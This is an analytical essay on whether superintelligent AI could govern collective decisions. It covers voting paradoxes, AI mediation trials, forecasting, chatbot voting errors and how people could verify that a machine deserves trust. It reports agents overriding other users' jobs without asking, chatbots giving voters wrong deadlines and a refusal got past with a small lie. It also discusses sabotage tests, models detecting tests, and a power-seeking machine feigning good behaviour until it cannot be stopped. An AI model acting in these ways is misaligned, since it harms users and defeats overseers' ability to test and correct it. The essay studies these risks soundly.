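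A machine can do at least as well as any team on problems small enough to search completely. Thompson points out that in Hong and Page's experiment, a program that checked all 2,000 options could never lose to a team. Their theorem excludes such a program by assuming that every solver sometimes fails. But no machine could check every possible budget, and a machine that checks only some of them may get stuck where a person would not. It is hard to say how long people would remain useful. For some years, strong chess players working with computers could beat computers playing alone, but today's programs are so strong that human partners rarely improve their moves.

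If people still see things the machine misses, Landemore's reasoning supports adding the machine to the discussion and keeping the people in it. It would support replacing them only if the machine already had every useful idea they could contribute.

### What only the nurse knows

People are most likely to know something the machine doesn't when it concerns their own lives and work. The economist Friedrich Hayek used this point to argue against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He observed that much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, and that each person has some that nobody else has. A nurse may know that patients miss the early appointments because the bus comes late. A central planner can't use such knowledge if it never reaches them, and much of it would be out of date by the time it did.

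Prices can avoid this problem. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know about the mine. Each manufacturer acts on what it knows, so no one has to collect all that knowledge in one place.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) say that AI weakens this argument in two ways. It can turn knowledge that people carry in their heads into records that others can use, and it lets a central office process far more information. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find that early evidence mostly fits these predictions. A health ministry whose machine listened to every nurse and read every bus timetable could learn why the early appointments were empty.

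Hayek's objection was therefore partly about slow clerks and missing data, which better machines can fix, but some of it still holds. People gain local knowledge largely because they have decisions to make with it, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation may discourage people from investing in their own skills. A nurse who no longer has any say over appointments may stop noticing who misses them. The machine could then be excellent at using local knowledge in its first year but have much less of it to use ten years later, unless its sensors and questions replaced what the staff used to notice.

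People may also have reasons to hide what they know. If a ministry asks each town how badly it needs a bridge, every town will be tempted to exaggerate. Voting has the same weakness. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that whenever a rule can produce three or more outcomes and no single person dictates the result, someone will sometimes have a reason to misrepresent their preferences or base their vote on how others will vote. A superintelligence might be able to tell when a town was exaggerating, or predict what people want without asking them. Doing this well would probably require watching people very closely, which many would not want.

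### When every option loses

Even if a superintelligent machine knew exactly how everyone ranks the options, the public as a whole might still have no consistent preference.

Three voters are deciding how to spend a surplus. Ann ranks a hospital first, a railway second and a tax cut third. Bob ranks the railway first, the tax cut second and the hospital third. Cat ranks the tax cut first, the hospital second and the railway third. Two of the three prefer the hospital to the railway (Ann and Cat), two prefer the railway to the tax cut (Ann and Bob), and two prefer the tax cut to the hospital (Bob and Cat). Whatever the government chooses, a majority would rather have something else, a paradox that Condorcet also discovered.

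In such a case, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner, even though each vote is fair. A chair who wants the tax cut can put the hospital against the railway first, then the winner, the hospital, against the tax cut. To get the railway, the chair would start with the tax cut against the hospital. A machine that knew everyone's rankings and controlled the agenda could steer a legislature this way without casting a vote.

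Arrow's theorem, which Arandjelovic used against machine lawmakers, shows that cleverer voting rules can't solve the problem in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved it in the middle of the twentieth century, asked for a method of combining rankings of three or more options that:

- gives a consistent ranking, with no cycles, whatever the individuals' rankings are;
- puts one option above another if everyone does;
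- orders any two options using only the way people rank those two, so that a change in what people think of the railway can't reverse the order of the hospital and the tax cut;
- does not simply follow one person's ranking every time.

Arrow proved that no method can do all four, so even a machine with unlimited computing power could not find one. A machine could avoid cycles by ignoring the voters and imposing its own ranking, but a human ruler could do the same without greater intelligence.

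Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but many real sets cause no trouble. If the only question is how much to spend on hospitals, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, then the amount favoured by the voter in the middle beats every other amount in a majority vote. The theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings alone, which don't show how strongly people feel. Ann might be desperate for a hospital while Bob barely cares whether he gets a railway or a tax cut. If the machine could measure how much each option mattered to each person on a common scale, it could use those measurements to break the cycle. A superintelligence might be far better than any government at measuring this for millions of people.

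### Conflicts that more knowledge cannot settle

Even a perfect measurement of everyone's welfare would not settle which option was best. Suppose one budget would leave three people with welfare levels of 9, 9 and 2, and another would leave them with 6, 6 and 5. Someone who cares only about total welfare will prefer the first budget, because its total is 20 rather than 17. Someone who gives priority to the worst off will prefer the second, because the worst-off person has 5 rather than 2. They disagree even though both know all the facts and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. A machine choosing between the budgets would have to decide how much equality matters, because there is no neutral way to rank them.

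Many political arguments that seem to be about values are partly about facts, such as whether a higher minimum wage would cost jobs. A very good forecaster could settle some of these arguments and greatly narrow others. If a machine could show that a proposed prison reform would reduce both crime and cruelty, many of the reform's opponents would have no objections left.

Supporters of machine rule can also reply that a superintelligence would find compromises that people miss. In the quarrel over the surplus, Ann may care mainly about emergency care, Bob about getting to work and Cat about her energy bills. A small clinic at the railway station, plus a heating rebate, might suit all three better than any of the original options. If everyone ranks the new plan first, the cycle no longer matters. Human negotiators sometimes find such deals, but they have little time and usually don't know what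 the other side would give up. A machine could compare millions of packages. Early experiments with AI mediators give some reason to take the idea seriously.

People probably haven't found most of the good compromises, so a machine that could find more of them could be a large benefit. Someone would still have to weigh values, because there are often several possible compromises and each favours someone different. If Ann would accept anything from a small clinic to a large one, and Cat any rebate from £100 to £500, someone has to decide who gets the better deal. Some conflicts leave very little room for compromise. A country can't half enter a war in a way that satisfies both its pacifists and its hawks, and people who believe that abortion is murder won't think it fair to trade changes to the time limit for a railway. A machine could also suggest compromises without having the final say,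 since people can recognise a plan that they all prefer.

How far a machine could improve on people's values depends partly on whether there are moral truths to discover. If there are, it might weigh patients against drivers more accurately, just as it might forecast floods more accurately. Otherwise, "more accurately" needs another meaning. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Condorcet's theorem requires some fact that makes one answer correct before anyone votes. They point out that this fact could be a standard a society has already built for itself, such as a shared commitment that no one should go hungry, rather than a moral truth independent of human beings. A machine could then be better or worse at working out what that standard required.

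Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether moral truths exist and still disagree. People who believe in them point to cases such as slavery, where earlier societies seem to have made a mistake that later ones corrected. Sceptics answer that informed and careful people still disagree about morality, and that a change in attitudes is not evidence of a discovery unless there was something to discover. A superintelligence might change this debate with new arguments, but it could not settle it just by announcing an answer, because its reliability about moral truth would also be in dispute.

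Even if moral truths exist, shared error is a serious danger. Slavery had defenders in many societies for thousands of years, and a majority vote in those societies would often have upheld it because most voters shared the same mistaken view. A machine that learned about morality from those societies' books might have learned the same mistake, and a thousand copies of it would have given the same answer. An exceptionally capable machine might have reasoned its way out of the mistake, as some people did. But a machine that weighted each moral view by its popularity would have given the early abolitionists' view very little weight, since they were often small minorities.

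If there are no moral truths beyond the standards people hold, a machine can still help people see what those standards imply and where they conflict. But when two standards conflict and people have no further standard for choosing between them, more intelligence would not reveal a correct choice.

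## What trials of AI in group decisions have shown

When people disagree about what is fair, a machine can still look for an arrangement that most of them will vote for. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with a game about sharing money.

Four strangers played online in blocks of ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received 10 or fewer, such as 2 each. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a referee then shared it out under a fixed rule.

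Suppose the rich player puts in 5 coins and the three poor players each put in both of theirs. The fund holds 11 coins, which grow to 17.6. An equal split gives everyone 4.4. A libertarian rule gives players what their own coins grew to, so the rich player gets 8 and the others 3.2 each. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they put in, so the rich player gets about 2.5 and the others about 5 each.

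All three rules have problems. Under an equal split, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, and contributions fell over the rounds. The libertarian rule keeps the rich player far ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example starts the round with 10 coins and ends with about 7.5, which gives that player a good reason to stop contributing.

Koster and colleagues used data from about 4,000 earlier players to train neural networks that imitated human play. An AI system then tested rules on these simulated players and adjusted the rules to win more votes. The final rule rewarded people for giving a large share of what they had, but paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

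Next, 2,508 new people played under the AI's rule and one of the other rules, labelled only A and B, then voted on which to play again for real money. The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against the equal split, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule. The researchers also trained 61 people as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Even so, 63% of players preferred the AI, though it had practised on far more games.

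Another version of the system, trained on simulated players who always maximised their own winnings, did worse. In unequal games it learned to give most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. Real rich players stopped contributing in response, and everyone ended up with less. A machine that designs policy by testing it on a simulated public can go badly wrong if real people behave differently.

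The players could also judge the rules unusually well because they had just spent ten rounds under each, whereas voters can't quickly try out two tax systems. Koster and colleagues warn that a machine built to win votes might sacrifice a minority to please the majority. They deny that their results support "AI government" and want elected people to keep control of carrying out policies.

### Finding words that a group can accept

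Some of the same researchers later turned to political arguments. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Botvinick and Summerfield, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free public discussion can make decisions legitimate.

Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts a range of possible group statements. Another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system picks a winner by treating these predictions as votes (so Arrow's theorem applies to it too). The members criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write a better one.

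The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), and the statements took account of dissenting views instead of just siding with the majority. Tessler and colleagues also found that participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the machine, whereas people who only read one another's opinions stayed as divided as before.

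This is good evidence that AI can help people reach agreement, although 56% is only modestly above the 50% expected from an even match. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result might have been different with professionals. On the other hand, the experiments took place in April and May 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then.

The value of the agreement is less clear. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine looks for common ground among people who are already informed and does nothing to inform them. A group that was wrong about crime rates could agree on a statement that repeated the error. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by the machine's developers, defines common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. It treats common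 ground as preparation for a negotiation or a decision. Five people may all accept that rail fares should be fair to both passengers and taxpayers, but they still have to decide what the fares should be.

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that an AI system that summarizes what people want should not make the decision itself. They think a people has no single, pre-existing will to measure, and that any summary depends partly on how its designers chose to combine individual views. They conclude that a summary can guide a decision but should not be binding.

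People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the AI will find common ground only among the people who take part.

### One machine for everyone, or one each?

An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but people still have to write them and return as the discussion continues. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf instead. If everyone had such a representative, much of politics could become bargaining between machines.

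In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when AI agents for different people compete for scarce resources. They tested five leading models in 77 simulated scenarios. In some, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic whose calendar was already full. Either a single agent served everyone or each user had a separate agent, usually with a way to message the others.

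The single agent nearly always did better. In the computing budget task, one agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams running the same model. In the clinic task, the single agent found a timely appointment for the urgent patient and a new one for the displaced patient in 84% of cases, compared with 70% for the team. Many agents in large teams never did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

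Better rules closed much of the gap between the teams and the single agent, so these results are weaker evidence for central control than they might seem. When the researchers told every agent at the clinic to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call, the team's success rate rose to 95%, well above the single agent's. In groups of four or eight agents acting as researchers, a team with a leader who ranked jobs by value also beat the single agent. The study tested only machines, so it doesn't show how a good human receptionist would have done.

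OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Runs in which they did this usually scored higher than the others. The score measured the value of the work done, using values the researchers had assigned to each job. This finding is more worrying because a machine government judged only by its total output would have the same incentive to override anyone whose plans were in the way.

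### Predicting events

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison between machines and people. Forecasters state a probability, and the usual penalty is the square of their error, so they lose the most points when they are confident and wrong. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance loses 0.04 points if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) describes ForecastBench, an ongoing competition between AI systems, experts and members of the public. Its questions are about future events, so no model can have read the answers. In October 2025 its organisers reported that the best human forecasters were still ahead, but that models were improving fast enough to catch up around the end of 2026. Models have become much more capable since then, so they may already have caught up.

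Tests on past events are harder to trust. *Programming Prescience* (2026) notes that a model may have had access to the outcome it is supposed to predict, and that users struggle to tell from test results how well a system will forecast the things they care about. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids the first problem by asking models about simulated worlds, including the strategy game FreeCiv. Researchers can also run a simulated world many times to estimate how likely each outcome was, which they can't do with a real election.

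More capable models generally made better forecasts in these worlds. Their ranking correlated strongly with their rankings on two leaderboards for real events (0.90 and 0.86), but much less with their ranking on ForecastBench (0.37). The models also set their upper estimates too low, both in FreeCiv and when forecasting historical measles cases. A health ministry that relied on such forecasts could run out of vaccine in the worst years.

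Ministers need to know what would change if they acted, such as whether a cash grant would keep more children in school, and even an excellent forecast of events may not tell them that. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tests whether AI can predict such effects by comparing its forecasts with the best guess someone could make by pooling the results of studies. That is a sensible standard, because a government can already pool studies without AI. The paper also confirms that consulting one model repeatedly adds little, since forecasts from identical requests had an average correlation of 0.97.

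### Telling voters when to register

Machines can also affect collective decisions by informing the people who decide. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on how chatbots handled questions before the midterm elections of November 2026. The report drew partly on a study of seven chatbots that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit.

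In October, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude gave voters in one Michigan district registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the nonprofit testing it partly used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the public website.

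Other tests also found many errors. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of answers to general questions in English had some fault. Most of these were incomplete or unclear, but 12% were inaccurate or outdated. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) examined more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. The chatbots often made errors by citing mistaken websites that seemed to have been written with AI. One error can spread to many machines at once in this way.

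These error rates would be more informative if compared with those of people using a search engine. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic". The voting tests also used consumer products that answer in seconds. A system that checked every deadline against the state's website would presumably avoid many of the mistakes.

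NPR also tried to get five chatbots to choose candidates in New York. All five refused at first. After a few prompts, often including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four of them gave lists of candidates to a fictional liberal voter and a fictional conservative one, but not to an independent. Google's Gemini refused all three. If the companies wanted to leave the choice to voters, a very small lie was enough to get around that. People would have much stronger reasons to lie to a machine with real authority.

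### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the rank of minister and the task of fighting corruption in government purchasing. Rama promised that Diella would gradually take over decisions about who won contracts. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human kept the formal power.

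Diella began as a chatbot. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that Albania's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Its best-documented work is clerical. It helps people obtain documents and use services on the government's website.

A year after the appointment, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Rama was still promoting Diella on 25 September 2026, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports.

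The investigation doesn't show that Diella did anything wrong, or that AI can't make procurement more honest. Auditors could test whether it does by comparing prices, numbers of bidders and upheld complaints before and after a machine took over. But even a machine designed to assess bids fairly would do little good if officials wrote the requirements for a new bridge so that only a friend's company could meet them, or if the people who maintained the machine could make it favor certain bidders.

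### How far success in mathematics carries over

AI systems have gotten Michigan's voter registration deadlines wrong, but systems of the same generation have done far better in mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Paliskara and colleagues mention that many AI agents worked on it together.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, for example, so a machine's thousands of failed attempts matter little, and people need to look only at the one that works. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it whenever it passes an automatic check.

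A government can't try a thousand budgets and keep the best, because there is no quick, agreed way to test a budget as there is for driving. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) add that there is no established science for choosing what goal to optimise a society for. They also doubt that one goal would be enough, because any single measure leaves out too much.

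Researchers can sometimes make an open-ended question checkable by changing it. Koster and colleagues asked what players would vote for instead of what is fair, and the Habermas Machine similarly relies on what people endorse. This is reasonable in a democracy, but it does little to support Bentham's Bulldog's case for machine rule, which depends on machines correcting the moral errors that people would vote to keep.

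Skill at tasks with checkable answers may still help with other tasks. More capable models also tend to be better forecasters, which suggests that general ability carries over to some messy problems, so we can't safely conclude from today's chatbots that a superintelligence would govern badly. But brilliance at mathematics would not be enough reason to trust one with a budget, because setting a budget requires choosing between groups such as hospital patients and drivers, and proving a theorem does not.

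### What nobody has tested

No trial has let a machine make binding decisions for a large population, over several years, on matters where people's values conflict.

People may react differently to a decision that binds them than to a statement from the Habermas Machine, which participants could dislike without losing anything. Someone whose local hospital closes may protest, sue or refuse to pay taxes. A machine that writes acceptable statements might still be bad at dealing with people who rejected them all and had to obey anyway.

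Long trials matter because people adapt in ways that ten rounds of a coin game are too short to reveal. Over several years, companies would learn which phrases in a bid got higher ratings from the machine, and officials might lose the skills they would need to take over again.

A larger trial could let a machine allocate part of the budgets of a dozen towns for five years, while a dozen similar towns carried on as before. Residents could vote at the end on whether to continue, and auditors could look for groups that had done badly even where the majority was satisfied. Good results would support the claim that machines can make some collective decisions well much more strongly than any evidence available today.

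Trials in towns would be weaker evidence about a permanent handover. The machine and its makers might behave well because the towns could cancel the arrangement. Nobody can run a trial of a machine that people can't remove, because being able to end the trial means being able to remove the machine.

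## Whether people could know that a machine deserves their trust

Anyone who wants a permanent handover has to judge the machine in advance. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) defines trust in an AI system as the assumption that it is accurate, and notes that a system can be accurate without being trusted, and vice versa. People might reject an accurate machine because their analysis failed to show how good it was, or accept an inaccurate one because their analysis was wrong. They could misjudge a machine's aims in the same ways, and aims are harder to measure than accuracy.

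### Plato's doctor

Plato raises this problem in *Charmides*, where Socrates questions Critias, who thinks that wisdom is a "science of science", or knowledge of who knows what. A ruler with this knowledge wouldn't need to understand medicine or navigation, only to pick out the people who did. Socrates objects that such a ruler couldn't tell a real doctor from one who "does not know but pretends or thinks that he knows", because only another doctor could do that.

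Critias was a real person who later helped run the oligarchy that replaced Athenian democracy after Sparta won the Peloponnesian War. Shells and Pebbles' *A Science of Science?* (2016) therefore reads the dialogue as an attack on would-be rulers who claim to be experts on expertise.

Patients without medical training can still use evidence they understand to decide whether to trust a doctor. They can see whether other patients recover, ask a second doctor, or find out whether the first one earns more by operating. But with a superintelligence, the results of a decision might take decades to appear, the second opinion might come from a similar machine, and people might not know what the machine had to gain.

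### When the gap is very large

Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and the people they govern. This doesn't require equal knowledge. Central bankers know far more about interest rates than most legislators, but legislators with a few economists on their staff can check whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. Rost calls this a bounded gap. The gap becomes radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the decision-maker well enough for such checks to work.

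The paper applies this idea to a fairly cautious arrangement. A superintelligence has authority in one area, such as checking that countries obey a treaty, and it at least tries to do its job. Elected governments keep all other powers. They can suspend or abolish the machine's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost still finds serious failures in four of the six aspects examined: the machine's right to rule, people's power to contest its decisions, the limits on its authority, and what happens if it breaks down.

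If nobody can follow a machine's reasoning, the natural way to judge it is by its track record. Rost sees two difficulties with this. First, the machine's decisions change the world, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them. If no country breaks a treaty for ten years, the machine may have deterred them from cheating, or they may never have meant to cheat. Second, the machine could predict and influence the statistics that people use to judge it. People could look for better statistics, but they might have to trust the machine to choose them, because it might be the only one able to tell which statistics reflected what people cared about.

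Human institutions usually have several checks, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but its governor still has to face a committee and can lose the job. Rost argues that a radical gap weakens all these checks at once, because each depends on people being able to evaluate the decision-maker. A committee that can't follow the machine's explanation also won't know whether to penalise the machine.

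Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Some American judges consult a program called COMPAS about the risk that a defendant will reoffend. People can't see its reasoning because its developer keeps the method secret, and disclosure would solve that. Rost expects that people couldn't follow a superintelligence's reasoning even if they saw it, because a superintelligence would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways people understand.

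People might be able to check a superintelligence's reasoning even if they couldn't have produced it themselves. Much reasoning, like a mathematical proof, is hard to discover but easy to check. A superintelligence's advantage might come largely from searching through more possibilities than people can, in which case it might be able to explain the best one in ordinary language. Nobody knows how much of governing is like this. People could probably follow the case for a new vaccination schedule, but perhaps not a forecast of war based on ten thousand weak correlations.

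The paper's conclusion also depends heavily on its definitions. If a radical gap means one across which oversight fails, then oversight fails across it by definition, and the open question is whether any real machine would be that far ahead of people who had other machines to help them. Rost considers only a single superintelligence and accepts that several could check one another. Rost also answers the complaint that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to rule out a superintelligent governor, pointing out that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This only partly answers the complaint, because it doesn't show that any superintelligence could have met them.

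### Six conditions, and who could check them

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions that AI systems should meet before people hand them most critical decisions. He suggests ways to check alignment, philosophical aptitude and practical testing. The other checks in this table are natural candidates.

| Condition | Possible check | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: the machine has no hidden schemes | See how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, and study its internal workings | Developers, government institutes, outside auditors |
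| Philosophical aptitude: it looks for moral truth and reasons well about it | Survey philosophers and set it difficult problems | Professional philosophers |
| No lock-in: it stays willing to revise its values | Give it new arguments and see whether it changes its mind for good reasons | Philosophers and developers |
| Coherence: its preferences are reasonably stable | Offer it the same choice in different words, months apart | Any laboratory with access |
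| Intelligence: it is able enough for the decisions it will make | Set it problems with known answers and score its forecasts | Specialists in each subject |
| Testing: it has already decided well when less was at stake | Let it run a company, then advise on larger decisions | Owners, auditors and governments |

Coherence and intelligence are the easiest to check. Unfortunately, a dangerous machine could have both.

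The condition against lock-in makes the others harder to check. Testers can examine only the values a machine has now, but Bentham's Bulldog wants it to keep revising them. A machine that passed every test in 2030 could have quite different values by 2040. Testers would need to judge how it revises its values as well as what they currently are. Bentham's Bulldog finds it encouraging that AI models already express concern about lock-in when asked, but this is weak evidence if developers have trained them to give answers that people like.

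To check philosophical aptitude, people would have to solve Plato's problem. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, argues that people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write. A student can see that Derek Parfit was a very good philosopher without being able to match him. Human philosophers could therefore identify machines somewhat better than themselves by grading how well the machines reason, rather than whether they agree with the graders. Those machines could then grade the next generation, and so on.

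On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that machines could evaluate their successors as well as this plan requires. If each generation has a 95% chance of choosing a sound successor, and any mistake carries forward, the chance of getting through ten generations without a mistake is only about 60%. The graders might also come to reward merely persuasive arguments. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best possible follower of Kant might be no better or worse a philosopher than the best possible utilitarian, so grading for skill might never settle which of them was right.

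Bentham's Bulldog finds a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would build several superintelligences that reason in different ways, with some relying more on intuition and others preferring simple theories. People would see which did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust its answers about ethics. This plan at least starts with questions whose answers people can check. But ethics may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with, as Bentham's Bulldog admits, and success in physics wouldn't show that a machine had them. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could ever build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, though he thinks even systems that fell short would probably get closer than people do.

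Shulman's plan also tests ability more than honesty, because a machine that wanted to mislead people would have every reason to tell the truth wherever they could catch it lying. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* similarly distinguishes the ability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it. Tests measure the ability much better than the disposition.

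Alignment is the hardest condition to check. A developer knows its own machine best but may lose a fortune if the machine fails a test. Outsiders have less to gain from a pass, and some already test models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe how the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. The institute confirmed no cases of sabotage, but after testing newer models it warned that good results in a limited number of scenarios don't show that models would never undermine such work. Testers can also look inside a model, but Rost notes that current methods pick out individual features and don't explain whole decisions.

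Bentham's Bulldog is confident that people will eventually find out whether a machine deserves their trust. He reasons that in 500 years they will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. But they might also be alive and comfortable, and wrongly believe they have solved it. A machine with slightly wrong values might have no reason to kill anyone, and one with terrible values might wait to act until nobody could stop it.

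### How sure people would need to be

How much evidence is enough depends on what people stand to gain and lose. Suppose a good handover is worth 10, a bad one costs 100, and leaving people in charge is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the machine is trustworthy, a handover is worth making only if

10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be above 100/110, or about 91%.

Suppose 100 of 200 machines are trustworthy, so people start out 50% confident in any one of them. On average, 95 of the trustworthy machines pass a test. If 40 of the untrustworthy ones also pass, then 95 of the 135 machines that passed are trustworthy, and people should be only about 70% confident in a machine that passed. If just 5 untrustworthy machines pass, people should be 95% confident, which is enough.

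The test's value depends mostly on how often bad machines pass it. If all 100 trustworthy machines passed along with 40 bad ones, confidence would rise only from 70% to 71%. To reach 91%, testers would need to get the pass rate for bad machines below about 9.5%. They would have trouble measuring that rate, because they would need machines they already knew to be untrustworthy. They could build some on purpose, but machines that became deceptive by accident might be better at hiding it.

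Recent models are also getting better at recognising tests, and a machine that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends and then stop. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the wider trend, in which several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. But knowing that it is being tested doesn't always improve a model's results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did.

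Repeating the test helps only if bad machines don't keep passing for the same reason. After three independent tests that each let through 40% of bad machines, people could be about 93% confident in a machine that had passed all three. But if the same 40% recognised every test and passed, people could be only about 68% confident, slightly less than after one test, because a few trustworthy machines would have failed by accident.

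People's confidence before the test matters too. Those who think that only one machine in five is trustworthy should be about 83% confident that a machine is trustworthy if it passes the stricter test, which only 5% of bad machines pass. Two people could therefore agree about what happened in the test and still disagree about whether to hand over power.

People need less confidence if they can reverse the decision. If they can always remove a bad machine after it has done 10 units of damage, the required confidence falls from 91% to 50%, so even the weaker test would be good enough. If removal works only half the time, the expected damage from a bad handover is 55 and people need to be about 85% sure. With 70% confidence, they should go ahead only if removal would work at least 85% of the time against untrustworthy machines, which are the ones most likely to resist.

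Delay can also be worth a lot. Suppose people are 70% confident in the machine after the weaker test, and that waiting a year would let them run the stricter test too but reduce the value of a good handover from 10 to 9. Handing over immediately would have an expected value of about −23. Waiting, and handing over only if the machine passed, would have an expected value of about 4.5 if the two tests were independent.

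Supporters of handover could object to valuing human rule at 0. If people who kept control would probably do great harm, such as by mistreating vast numbers of digital minds, human rule should have a negative value. Setting it at −25 would lower the required confidence from 91% to 68%, and the weaker test would be enough. Much of the disagreement about how carefully to test machines comes from disagreement about how badly people would govern without them.

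### Earning trust gradually

Bentham's Bulldog, an optimist, wants machines to build up a record of low-stakes decisions first, so that people don't have to rely on one examination. If a machine made 1,000 such decisions without misbehaving, people could be 95% confident that it misbehaved in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 decisions of that kind.

Seizing power, however, is a different kind of decision. A machine with the goal of gaining power would have good reason to run a company honestly for years. Bentham's Bulldog partly anticipates this by asking for good behaviour in important situations where the machine could misbehave. But testers would either have to fake those situations, which the machine might detect, or give it a real opportunity to do serious harm.

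He also suggests requiring several machines to agree. Governments could require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to all support a plan, while human and AI investigators check that the machines aren't colluding. Suppose people think each of three machines has a 70% chance of being trustworthy, and that any trustworthy one would notice and block a disastrous plan. If the machines' faults are independent, the chance that at least one is trustworthy is about 97%, which is above 91%.

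But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and they might share faults in their aims too. If there is a 10% chance that some common feature of their training has made all three untrustworthy, and people are still 70% confident in each, the chance that at least one is trustworthy falls to about 89%, which is just too low. The arrangement could still be safer than this, because three untrustworthy machines might have different aims and fail to agree on a plan.

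A third proposal is to extend trust gradually. Small handovers are safer mainly because people can recover from them. Suppose a city lets a machine write its bus timetable. If a good timetable brings 1 unit of benefit, and a bad one does 2 units of harm before the city brings back the old one, the city needs to be only 67% sure that the timetable will be good. It will also learn something about the machine either way. Reducing the scale of a handover isn't enough by itself. If a good trial brings 0.1 units of benefit and a bad one does 1 unit of harm, people still need to be 91% sure.

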